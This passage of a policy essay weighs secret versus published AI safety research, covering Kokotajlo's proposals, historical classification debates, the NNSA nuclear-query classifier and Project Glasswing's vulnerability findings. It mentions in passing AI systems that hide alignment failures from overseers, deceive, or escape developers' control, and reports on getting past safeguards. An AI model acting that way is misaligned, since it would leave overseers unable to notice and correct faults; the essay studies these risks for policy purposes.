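- a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of a new model.

These are sensible substitutes for outside criticism, but the project would have chosen and cleared all of the auditors and dissenters.

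*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of misuse as low under a US national project, partly because fewer people would have access to the technology, and as high if private companies continue under light regulation. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. Barnett and Scher prefer a different policy to either, and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that secrecy does more against terrorists than against misaligned AI.

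The value of a delay also depends on timing. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, Kannegieter (2024) warned that officials who believe AGI is three years away can justify nearly anything, including measures that stifle the collaboration safety research needs. Those measures would be unnecessary if AGI were a decade away. Several of his technical reasons for expecting slower progress now look weak, and models do well on the abstract puzzles he cited as a barrier. His point about urgency still applies to how long secrecy should last. If the next two or three years are decisive, that supports keeping an algorithm secret for two or three years, whereas the default period for classified information is ten.

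### The graphite measurement of 1940

Advocates of secrecy have one very good historical example. To build a nuclear reactor, physicists in 1940 needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, a rare form of water that was hard to obtain.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, had been asking colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission in case Nazi Germany used the results. Most of them disliked the idea, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi finished measurements which suggested that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. Szilard asked him to withhold them. Fermi lost his temper and called the request absurd, but eventually agreed.

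A few months later, in Heidelberg, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the same property and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no American paper to check his result against, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that this wrong turn "ultimately doomed" the German bomb project.

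Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of classification for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is more careful. In a passage that Mark and Scher quote, he says the Germans ignored graphite for the rest of the war and never got enough heavy water for key experiments. He writes that their efforts "might have been significantly different" with the American results. Even a working reactor would have left Germany a long way from a bomb, and Mark and Scher themselves point out that atomic weapons needed infrastructure on a scale that only governments could supply.

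Even the careful version shows that withholding a single result can mislead a rival for years. It also depended on conditions that AI research may not meet:

- The secret was one measurement, and few people knew it.
- Germany's own measurement failed. Szilard had no way of knowing that it would, and if Bothe had got the right answer, Fermi's silence would have achieved very little.
- Graphite was already an obvious candidate, so the Germans lacked only a correct number. In AI, a rival with a comparable model can repeat a hacking test many times, and one bad result is less likely to settle the matter.
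- The physicists chose to keep quiet. Fermi later stressed that secrecy began with physicists and not with generals. His decision is therefore at least as good an argument for voluntary restraint by researchers as for a classification law.

The story is also a warning to those who cite it in favour of classification. Bothe's mistake lasted because nobody who knew better could correct it. Suppose an American team working in secret wrongly concludes that its alignment method has removed a model's tendency to deceive. An outsider who could find the error will never see the test. Fermi's silence is good evidence that secrecy can delay a rival, but Bothe's mistake shows that a research programme is at risk of keeping its errors when it can't compare its results with anyone else's.

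### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

The compilation argument concerns facts that are harmless individually but dangerous together, unlike the graphite measurement, which was valuable on its own. American officials can already classify some such compilations. AI could make the problem worse because a model can read and connect thousands of scattered documents far faster than a human analyst.

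The Pentagon has made this argument officially. On 30 July 2026 its weapons-testing office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. It said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American infrastructure and defences (*Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, 2026). The reports are now on a secure network, and readers need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check.

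The reports were about weapons, but the argument could be extended to AI safety. Suppose one paper describes the kinds of request that get past a model's safeguards, another gives the model's success rate against old industrial software, and a water company's public tender names the software it runs. A patient adversary could get a good part of the way to a plan of attack by combining the three, even though none of them is one by itself. Unlike the argument about decisive algorithms, this one could justify hiding quite ordinary findings about a model's dangers.

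The main weakness of this argument is that it has no obvious limit, since almost any fact about a system might complete an adversary's picture of it. The Pentagon restricted the reports without classifying them. Classification would at least have required an official to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The Pentagon's reported statement cites no case in which an adversary had used the reports in this way. Some of them had been public for decades, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted them probably has copies, so the restriction will mainly protect future reports.

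Critics suspect other motives. The testing office had shrunk from 126 staff to 30 and had lost oversight of 90 weapons programmes. Earlier in the year, defence officials had blocked public release of an annual audit of the F-35 fighter by labelling it controlled unclassified information. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding reports of malfunctioning weapons could lead to service members' deaths. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that a 1983 law requires unclassified annual reports and that a 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post them online.

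Officials have tried a milder remedy before. After the attacks of September 2001, they also took the reports off the website, but only briefly, and they still gave printed copies to news organisations. That made bulk collection harder without shutting out every outside reader. A similar approach might work for AI safety results, with known researchers getting the full data on request and the public getting a summary. Defenders can compile facts too, and a water company that could still read all three documents in the example above might notice the danger and replace its software before an attack.

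## The case for publishing safety research

The main advocates of openness would still keep a good deal secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doesn't want terrorists to get the weights of the most capable models. The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes publishing the methods for keeping models under control, but not the research that makes models more powerful. These advocates disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about who should be able to check the safety work.

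### Who would check a secret project

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) explains why Kokotajlo no longer thinks openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He had expected openness to set off an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not an American company announces its progress. He had also overlooked how much a developer can reveal about a model without releasing its weights. And he had put too much faith in good people getting to AGI first. He now expects enough chaos that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

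He guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected developers to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear competitors and a public backlash. Meanwhile, a few dozen people inside the company would have to work out whether the latest system could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak.

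Kokotajlo worries about the small numbers because some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Most faults don't do this, and engineers can deal with them by trial and error. He gives the example of SpaceX, whose Starship rocket kept blowing up despite detailed simulations until the engineers found each problem and tried again. That approach works badly when the system hides the problem. If the model is also far more capable than its overseers, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic.

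American defence advisers raised a similar concern long before AI. In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz warned that classifying technical information could do far more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review". The Moynihan Commission, which Congress set up to study government secrecy, quoted the warning in its 1997 report.

Kokotajlo's remedy starts with chief executives promising not to build AGI in secret. Voluntary commitments and regulation would then require the following:

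- Once its models reach an agreed score on certain benchmarks, a company posts its best internal results on a public leaderboard.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get access to every model the company is still using internally, so that they can attack it and do alignment research on it. They work through an API, which means that they send requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights. The company monitors them heavily.
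- The company publishes a "safety case", a document explaining why it thinks it isn't endangering the public, and invites comments on it.
- Employees may criticise the safety case in public without clearing their words with the company first.

Kokotajlo thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. If a company had 30 people working on it, 10,000 outsiders would be over 300 times as many, though plenty would work part-time and know little about how the company trained the model. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, and says he is less confident in these policies than in the argument behind them.

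Commenters on the post raised two serious objections. The first is that this much openness would help competitors. Scores and employees' remarks show which line of research is working, and they help other companies raise money. Competitors could also train their own models on the answers that outsiders collect. Kokotajlo replies that China's government will mostly know already through spying, and that a safety case doesn't help anyone race faster. His reply is weaker for a second American company, which probably can't spy as well as a state. Another commenter answered that a rule would bind every company, so the important question is whether companies spend less on safety when their competitors are close behind. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence on that.

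The second objection is that someone could misuse the model. To test what attackers could do with a model, researchers often want a version without its trained refusals, and AI companies have generally not given academics such versions. An honest tester's requests can look exactly like an attacker's, which makes monitoring harder. One suggestion in the comments was to limit how much each researcher can use the model and have people review roughly one in every thousand conversations, with help from AI. That might catch a persistent attacker, but it could easily miss one who needs only a single good answer.

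No AI company appears to have offered access on anything like this scale. The restricted release of Mythos 5 in June 2026 reached only a little over 100 institutions. Kokotajlo expected companies to resist, so he wants regulation as well as promises. But in June 2026 the administration that would have to write the regulation also told its own testing centre to stop publishing.

### Why a rival's safety can be worth having

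A country may gain when a rival copies its alignment methods, even though it would lose out if the rival copied its missile designs, because an AI system that escapes its developers' control in one country could do damage in every other.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* bases its case on this difference. It supposes that the United States has invented a better way to detect deceptive answers, or a training procedure that keeps a model's goals from drifting. If the government classifies the method, rivals keep using less safe methods, and the risk that somebody loses control of a model hardly changes. If the government publishes it, American models keep their lead in capability and rivals' models become safer. The essay considers this a very small loss of lead time in exchange for a much larger reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

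To use invented numbers, suppose an American and a Chinese developer each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of a powerful system, and either accident would harm both countries. Suppose also that an American method halves the risk for whoever uses it.

| What happens | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the method and both go ahead | 19% |
| Only the American developer uses it and both go ahead | 14.5% |
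| The method is public and both use it | 9.75% |
| Only the American developer has it and the Chinese developer holds back | 5% |

If the Chinese developer will go ahead regardless, publishing cuts the total risk by about a third. If it would otherwise have waited until somebody solved the problem, publishing almost doubles the risk, because people are more willing to switch on a safer system. The case for sharing depends a lot on whether rivals would hold back. Kokotajlo thinks they won't, and Aschenbrenner's warnings about a Chinese project suggest he doesn't expect much restraint either.

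Helping a rival in this way has a Cold War precedent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It suggests that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer in its own interest. But it adds that help with safety could also advance China's AI capabilities, and that it may be safer to discuss only risk management and incident reporting, not technical matters.

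The objection is harder to answer in the case of dictators, because a good alignment method might give them machines obedient enough to replace human enforcers. The essay itself argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on enforcers with families and moral limits, and that autonomous systems would free them from that dependence. A supporter of publication could reply that a regime might well deploy an unreliable system anyway, which would endanger its neighbours as well as its own people. That reply is more persuasive to someone who worries more about AI that nobody controls than about AI under a dictator's control.

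As a safeguard, the essay proposes reciprocity, through international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a duty on every developer to disclose alignment failures. However, an inspection treaty would take years to negotiate. If a government published its methods before then, a rival could use them and share nothing in return.

The essay also overstates its case in places. It repeatedly says that publishing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically", but admits that reinforcement learning from human feedback improves both alignment and capability. For such mixed methods, it proposes trying to remove the details that help with capability and accepting a small loss where this can't be done. An independent authority would decide what counts as an alignment improvement. This is sensible, but officials would have to make much the same judgement as they would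 under a classification rule. The essay offers no measurements of how often methods improve alignment without also improving capability.

Its list of things to publish includes model tests and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The argument about rivals is weaker for these. A report on how to get past a safeguard may not help anyone build a more capable model, but it can still help an attacker. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive information that could leak to a rival. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for alignment methods and weaker for findings about dangerous capabilities that contain details about weapons.

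### Treating AI as a matter of national survival

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics object to how he frames the whole subject. They draw on securitisation theory, a school of international relations that examines how leaders turn an issue into a question of survival, after which the public accepts measures it would normally reject, such as mass surveillance or detention without trial.

In his 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears applied this theory to ten attempts to have something treated as a threat to all of humanity. He found that they tended to fail when the great powers came to see the issue as one of national survival. The plan for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War failed in this way, while efforts on the ozone hole were much more successful.

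The critics put Aschenbrenner's work on the side of national survival. He says he is only predicting a government AGI project, but they argue that his writing helps create the enormous political support such a project would need. He also claims that a country with a long lead could stop and spend six months on alignment. They respond that a security establishment that has raced to get ahead may not notice that its lead is long enough to stop. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War it worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

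If safety research were classified, security officials would decide what to release. After 1945, many of the scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy lost influence as security officials took over the issue. Alignment researchers inside a secret AGI project could lose influence in the same way.

But the critique has limits as an argument for publication. Ten cases are not many, and they had other causes. The Soviet Union, for example, had its own reason to distrust the atomic plan, since the Americans already had the bomb. If Aschenbrenner is right about the military value of AI and about China's intentions, objecting to how he talks about them is a weak reply. Governments could also protect model weights better through ordinary policy, which at least some of these critics would accept.

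### "Security by accomplishment"

The same dispute over open science arose in the early 1980s. In August 1982, the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego a few days before it began. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, was then leading the National Academy of Sciences study that informed Reagan's 1985 directive on open research.

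*What price security?* (Corson, 1983) lists a former director of the NSA and a former Under Secretary of Defense among the 19 members of Corson's panel. All of the members had security clearances, and six received intelligence briefings at the highest level. They concluded unanimously that, compared with the other leaks to the Soviet Union, open scientific communication did not threaten America's near-term military position.

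The panel recommended a strategy it called "security by accomplishment", in which the country would stay safe by inventing things faster than its adversaries. It reasoned that scientists would invent faster if they could talk freely. The panel accepted that adversaries would read the results, but thought American industry and the armed forces could turn new findings into technology quickly enough to stay ahead.

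That last assumption seems less likely to hold for AI, where a capable Chinese company may be able to use a published training method about as quickly as an American company could. This is a problem for publishing research that makes models more powerful, but less of one for publishing alignment methods, which advocates of publication want rivals to adopt quickly.

Corson's panel still wanted to classify information with direct military relevance. For a few grey areas it would have allowed milder controls on university research, but only on a technology that met all of these conditions:

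- It is developing rapidly, and basic science reaches application quickly.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that also has the technology guards it at least as well.

Most AI research now meets the first condition. An alignment method would often fail the third, because it gives a rival little military advantage unless it also makes models more capable or more usable as weapons. It would fail the fourth if researchers in a country with looser controls already had it. A new technique for automated hacking could meet all four. The test therefore separates kinds of AI research better than a blanket rule would.

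Even then, the controls were light. The government could keep citizens of certain countries from working directly on a project it funded. A researcher would send a manuscript to the sponsoring agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes. The agency could not require changes, but it could still classify the research or cancel the contract.

Cryptographers had already voluntarily sent about 50 papers to the NSA for comment, and Corson believed the agency had suggested changes to only a couple. AI companies and universities might copy this arrangement, but the panel doubted it would work in other fields. Cryptography was small enough that everyone in it knew everyone else, and AI safety is probably already too large for that.

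Corson also describes how Congress had told officials to base their export rules on a list of militarily important technologies. The list ran to 700 pages and was classified Secret as a whole, so people who faced heavy fines could not read the document behind the rules. Developers who were not in the government's August 2026 briefing on its AI framework might recognise this absurdity. Corson says that officials ran the system more intelligently than this sounds. His panel recommended "high walls around narrow areas".

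The panel's work has two limits as a guide to AI. It concentrated on government-funded university research, and Corson says it did not address important questions about industry, where much of today's frontier work happens. Officials also did not wait for its advice to gain acceptance. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*, Academy staff complained by the middle of the decade that policymakers were pursuing new secrecy rules before the government had reached a consensus.

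### Overclassification

Corson might have accepted a classification rule that covered only a few truly dangerous findings. Many advocates of openness doubt that such a rule would stay narrow, and the history of American classification supports their doubt.

The best-known account is the 1997 report of the commission that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. According to its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, officials took about 3.6 million new classification actions in 1995, nearly 400,000 of them at the Top Secret level. Some two million officials and a million people in industry could classify information. Government vaults held over 1.5 billion pages that were more than 25 years old and still secret. The report's chapter *Rethinking Classification* concludes that officials classify more than national security requires, often by habit.

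The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public can't know. It also argued that overclassification weakens the protection of real secrets, because people stop respecting a stamp they see on everything. That risk should worry supporters of classification too. If a government project marked all of its safety research Secret, its staff might come to treat instructions for a cyberattack as casually as a routine test report.

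These figures don't show how many of the 3.6 million actions were mistaken, and they come from a time when far more records were on paper. The commission still wanted strict protection for information that could aid terrorists. That would surely cover instructions for getting a model to help make a pathogen, but it might not cover the mere fact that a model can help.

Incentives explain much of overclassification. A Brennan Center report on the subject lists officials' fear of the consequences of failing to protect something sensitive, the ease of classifying a document, and the lack of reward for challenging a bad decision. An official who releases a damaging test result could lose their career, but if they withhold a result that would have helped a hospital, probably nobody will ever find out.

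The Moynihan Commission wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Commission members who sat in Congress introduced a bipartisan bill (Congressional Research Service, *Managing Secrecy*), but it did not become law. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, told Congress in 2016 that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out (*National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*).

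Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, following the 9/11 Commission's finding that overclassification and poor intelligence sharing had contributed to the September 2001 attacks. The attacks are probably the best-known case in which secrecy hurt the country's own defences, although much of the failure was between government agencies and had little to do with what the public could read. The National Security Archive's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013) criticises the Act for not defining overclassification and for missing the larger problem of documents that meet the standard for classification but should not be secret. A government test of a new model's hacking skills could easily be one of them, since it would meet the standard but a hospital might still benefit from reading it.

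## The case for secret tests with shared results and selected access

Some people in this debate want a middle course between a secret programme and full publication. The government could withhold what an attacker could use directly, such as test problems, working attack code and details of unfixed flaws, but the rest would go to defenders quickly. De Mooy similarly thinks classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the fact that a review happened, how long it took or how it ended.

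Suppose officials test a new model on 50 break-in tasks that use copies of real power stations' software, and find that it can take over a station's network without human help. An attacker would learn a lot from the tasks. A utility mainly needs to know the result, so that it installs security updates within days instead of months. Officials could publish that result in a sentence without revealing any of the tasks.

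The two aren't always easy to separate. If the model has found an unknown flaw in one brand of controller, a warning that helps the utility would also help an attacker. Supporters of the middle position would then tell the people who can fix the flaw, or lend them the model, before anyone else hears of it. Most of the position's problems come from having to choose those people.

### A public threshold and a secret test

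Export controls have combined public thresholds with secret assessment methods for decades. The US government published the key lengths at which its rules applied to encryption and the performance figures at which they applied to computing hardware, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy cites both as precedents for AI, because a company could measure its own product against the published figure and know whether the rules applied.

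For frontier models, the procedure might go like this:

1. The government publishes the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review, and how much evidence it requires.
2. A developer compares its model with that description, ideally before training ends.
3. If the model seems to qualify, the developer submits it and the NSA runs its classified tests.
4. The government announces the outcome and leaves out the technical findings.

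The June 2026 order keeps both the tests and the threshold secret, so a developer has nothing to compare its model with. The closest substitute is a social media post by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Federal News Network quotes him as saying that the framework should apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Two honest companies could easily disagree about what counts as a step-change.

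The comparison with encryption has a weakness, though, because nobody sets a model's hacking skill in a specification, as an engineer does with the length of a key. Testers have to measure the skill, and the result depends on the tools and time they give the model. Even a carefully worded public threshold would therefore leave room for argument about whether a model had crossed it.

Computing power is easier to measure, and lawmakers have already used it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill from 2026, and California's SB 1047 both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations during training, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>. But better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and further training that uses little computation can give a finished model new skills without taking it over the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use the number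 only as a first screen, then test what the model can do. That seems right to me, since a developer needs a number it can check early and the government needs a test that is hard to game.

### The filter for nuclear-weapons questions

Secret testing can also produce something useful to people without clearances. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The company could hardly have run these tests alone, because its staff are not allowed to see much of the information that the model must not reveal.

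After a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It deliberately kept the list at a classification level low enough to share with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier, which sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

Checking the classifier was harder because the NNSA couldn't share its classified material and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the agency provided, ran the classifier on them and sent back the results. The agency checked whether each label was right, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

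FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% correctly overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts.

Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 in all, the perfect record on harmless prompts is based on only 80 or so examples. Real conversations about nuclear topics are mostly harmless, and the classifier did make mistakes on some of them. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified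 these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

The public got the test figures and a description of the method, but Anthropic's announcement does not include the list of indicators. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

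This arrangement is unusually easy to apply to nuclear weapons because the government holds most of the secret knowledge and very few honest users need it. In cybersecurity, private researchers often know as much as officials do, and a defender's question can look exactly like an attacker's. A filter based on the NSA's tests could block many of the people it was supposed to protect. It would also do little for open-weight models, because anyone running one on their own machine can leave the filter off.

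### Giving defenders the model first

When a filter would get in defenders' way, a developer can restrict the users instead. Differential access means giving chosen defenders a capability earlier than the general public, or instead of it. In practice, it can be loose or very strict:

| Form | Who gets the capability | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release with extra help | Everyone; important defenders also get money, training or a head start | Freely available models can already do much the same | Criminals get it too |
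| Tiers | Vetted defenders get a version with fewer safeguards; everyone else gets the ordinary one | Serious but limited potential for misuse | Vetting takes time and staff, and small organisations wait |
| Refusal by default | A handful of defenders under close supervision | The model would give ordinary criminals the skills of a state's hackers | Most defenders are unprepared if an attacker steals or builds a similar model |

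A developer first has to measure what the model can do. A cautious developer goes by the model's best score in any area, so a model that is very good at finding flaws but very bad at hiding inside a network still counts as highly capable. The developer then rates each defender on how safely it could handle the model and how many people depend on that defender.

These two ratings often conflict. A water utility may serve a whole city and have one overworked person in charge of computer security. If criminals stole that person's password, they could use the model too. One solution is for the developer or a government agency to keep control of the model, use it to attack the utility's systems with the utility's permission, and give the utility a list of weaknesses. That requires less trust in the utility, but somebody still has to decide which utilities to test and who will repair the weaknesses.

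### Who got into Project Glasswing and Daybreak

The largest trial of differential access so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a large nonprofit.

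Anthropic began with about 50 partners. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June, from over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company said it had looked for partners whose software would cause catastrophic harm if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a regional hospital or a volunteer's little-known program would affect far fewer.

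The early agreements that gave partners access also contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic said the partners had asked for. In May it loosened the terms so that partners could share their findings with other companies, governments, the press and the public, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported. Without that change, useful warnings could have stayed among the members of a programme meant to protect everyone.

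OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May. It used GPT-5.5 and a tool called Codex Security, and put more emphasis on building protection into software from the start. OpenAI said Daybreak would combine wider defensive use with verification and "proportional safeguards", since the same skills could help attackers. ITPro's account of the launch does not include the number of participants or of flaws repaired, so it is hard to say whether Daybreak has chosen its defenders any better than Glasswing.

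### What the model found and how much people fixed

Anthropic's first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. The update gives no total for the partners' flaws that had been fixed.

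More is public about open-source software, which Anthropic itself scanned. The May figures below for reported and patched flaws come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
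| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled, but nearly nine in ten were still unpatched. Human review is one reason for the backlog. By November, security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, and had confirmed 94.2% of the ones they checked as real.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings several times. In September, he counted 202 entries marked as fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November that number had risen only to 217, while duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,654 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Garrity called the findings "underwhelming" and asked how Anthropic's figure of 94.2% accounted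 for duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic has since explained that it stopped counting duplicates among its reported flaws, which is why some totals fell in November (Anthropic, 2026, *About this dashboard*).

Garrity counts 217 fixes, about a third of the 629 that Anthropic claims. Both counts cover nearly the same number of reported flaws, so the gap probably comes from how each records a repair. Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which gives a rate of about 0.6%. That is rather harsh, because Anthropic hasn't yet told anybody about most of those flaws. Even by the company's own numbers, though, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

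The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. There is some outside evidence against his first claim. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, although these test more than the ability to find flaws.

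Anthropic has a partial answer to the second point. Its ledger contains hashes of unpublished findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes a finding, outsiders can check that the company hasn't rewritten it. The hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious. But a government that kept its model tests secret could use the same method to let a later inspector tell whether anyone had altered the results.

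### Small maintainers and foreign defenders

The main objection to selected access is that the selectors will favour large, well-connected organisations. Glasswing's first partners fit that description, and so do many of the institutions the US government cleared for Mythos 5 in June. De Mooy argues that researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups will never have the standing to negotiate their way onto the government's list without published criteria.

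Foreign defenders can also lose access by government order. Anthropic included organisations from other countries in its June expansion, but ten days later the Commerce Department's order cut off every foreign national from Anthropic's newest models, and the partial reversal covered only US institutions. This can hurt Americans too. An American hospital may depend on a program that someone in Sweden maintains, and it gains nothing if that person has to wait for access.

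Supporters of selected access reply that the partners' repairs protect everyone else. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic gets the fix with its next update, without needing access to the model. Each additional user would also be another person attackers could steal access from. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely used software.

This approach works less well for organisations that update slowly. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a new patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for attacking anyone who hasn't installed it. A clinic that takes three months to update could therefore be in more danger for a while after Microsoft releases a patch than before. The clinic also gets no help with old or custom-built software that no partner maintains.

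Anthropic doesn't claim that Glasswing had enough partners. In June it wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With about 200 partners, Glasswing had reached at most one in a thousand of them. Anthropic also expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so a long wait could harm those left out.

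Since then Anthropic has widened access without handing over the model. In August it let customers of its Claude Security product scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of findings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says this gives defenders the capabilities "without the model becoming accessible to those who might misuse it". But the product is for business customers, according to SecurityWeek, and a small hospital usually doesn't own the code of the software it runs.

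Anthropic added $35 million in model credits for open-source projects to $4 million in earlier donations. TNW (2026) reported that the grants would pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work and preventing whole classes of attack. But credits pay for AI, and many maintainers mainly need more people. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

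Daniel Stenberg's experience shows how extra reports can become a burden. He maintains curl, a tool that a huge number of programs use to transfer data. By 6 November he had received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34. Of those, nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws. This is only one project, but its record contrasts with Anthropic's assessment that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws the company had reported by November went straight to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false. Anthropic says those maintainers had asked for unverified reports.

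In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets open-source maintainers request a check. It gives small projects the access they lacked, but they have to sort the results themselves. Garrity complains that this burden is shifting onto the people Glasswing promised to help.

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. Anthropic explained that these users were fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. So the objection to exclusion is strongest for organisations that have the staff to use a restricted model but can't get access, such as a foreign utility or a small security firm. For a volunteer like Stenberg, more access may help less than a colleague who can check the reports.

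### Proposals to repair the framework

The US government plans to get warnings to defenders through its own clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, which the June order required. It is supposed to collect findings, coordinate scans and advise on what to fix first. But Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* points out that the announcement left open which infrastructure operators would receive the findings, how long members could keep them private and whether software companies could warn their customers. If its membership is narrow, Gold Eagle would repeat Glasswing's problem at the federal level.

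In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to the framework for reviewing models, both of which would leave the tests classified. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

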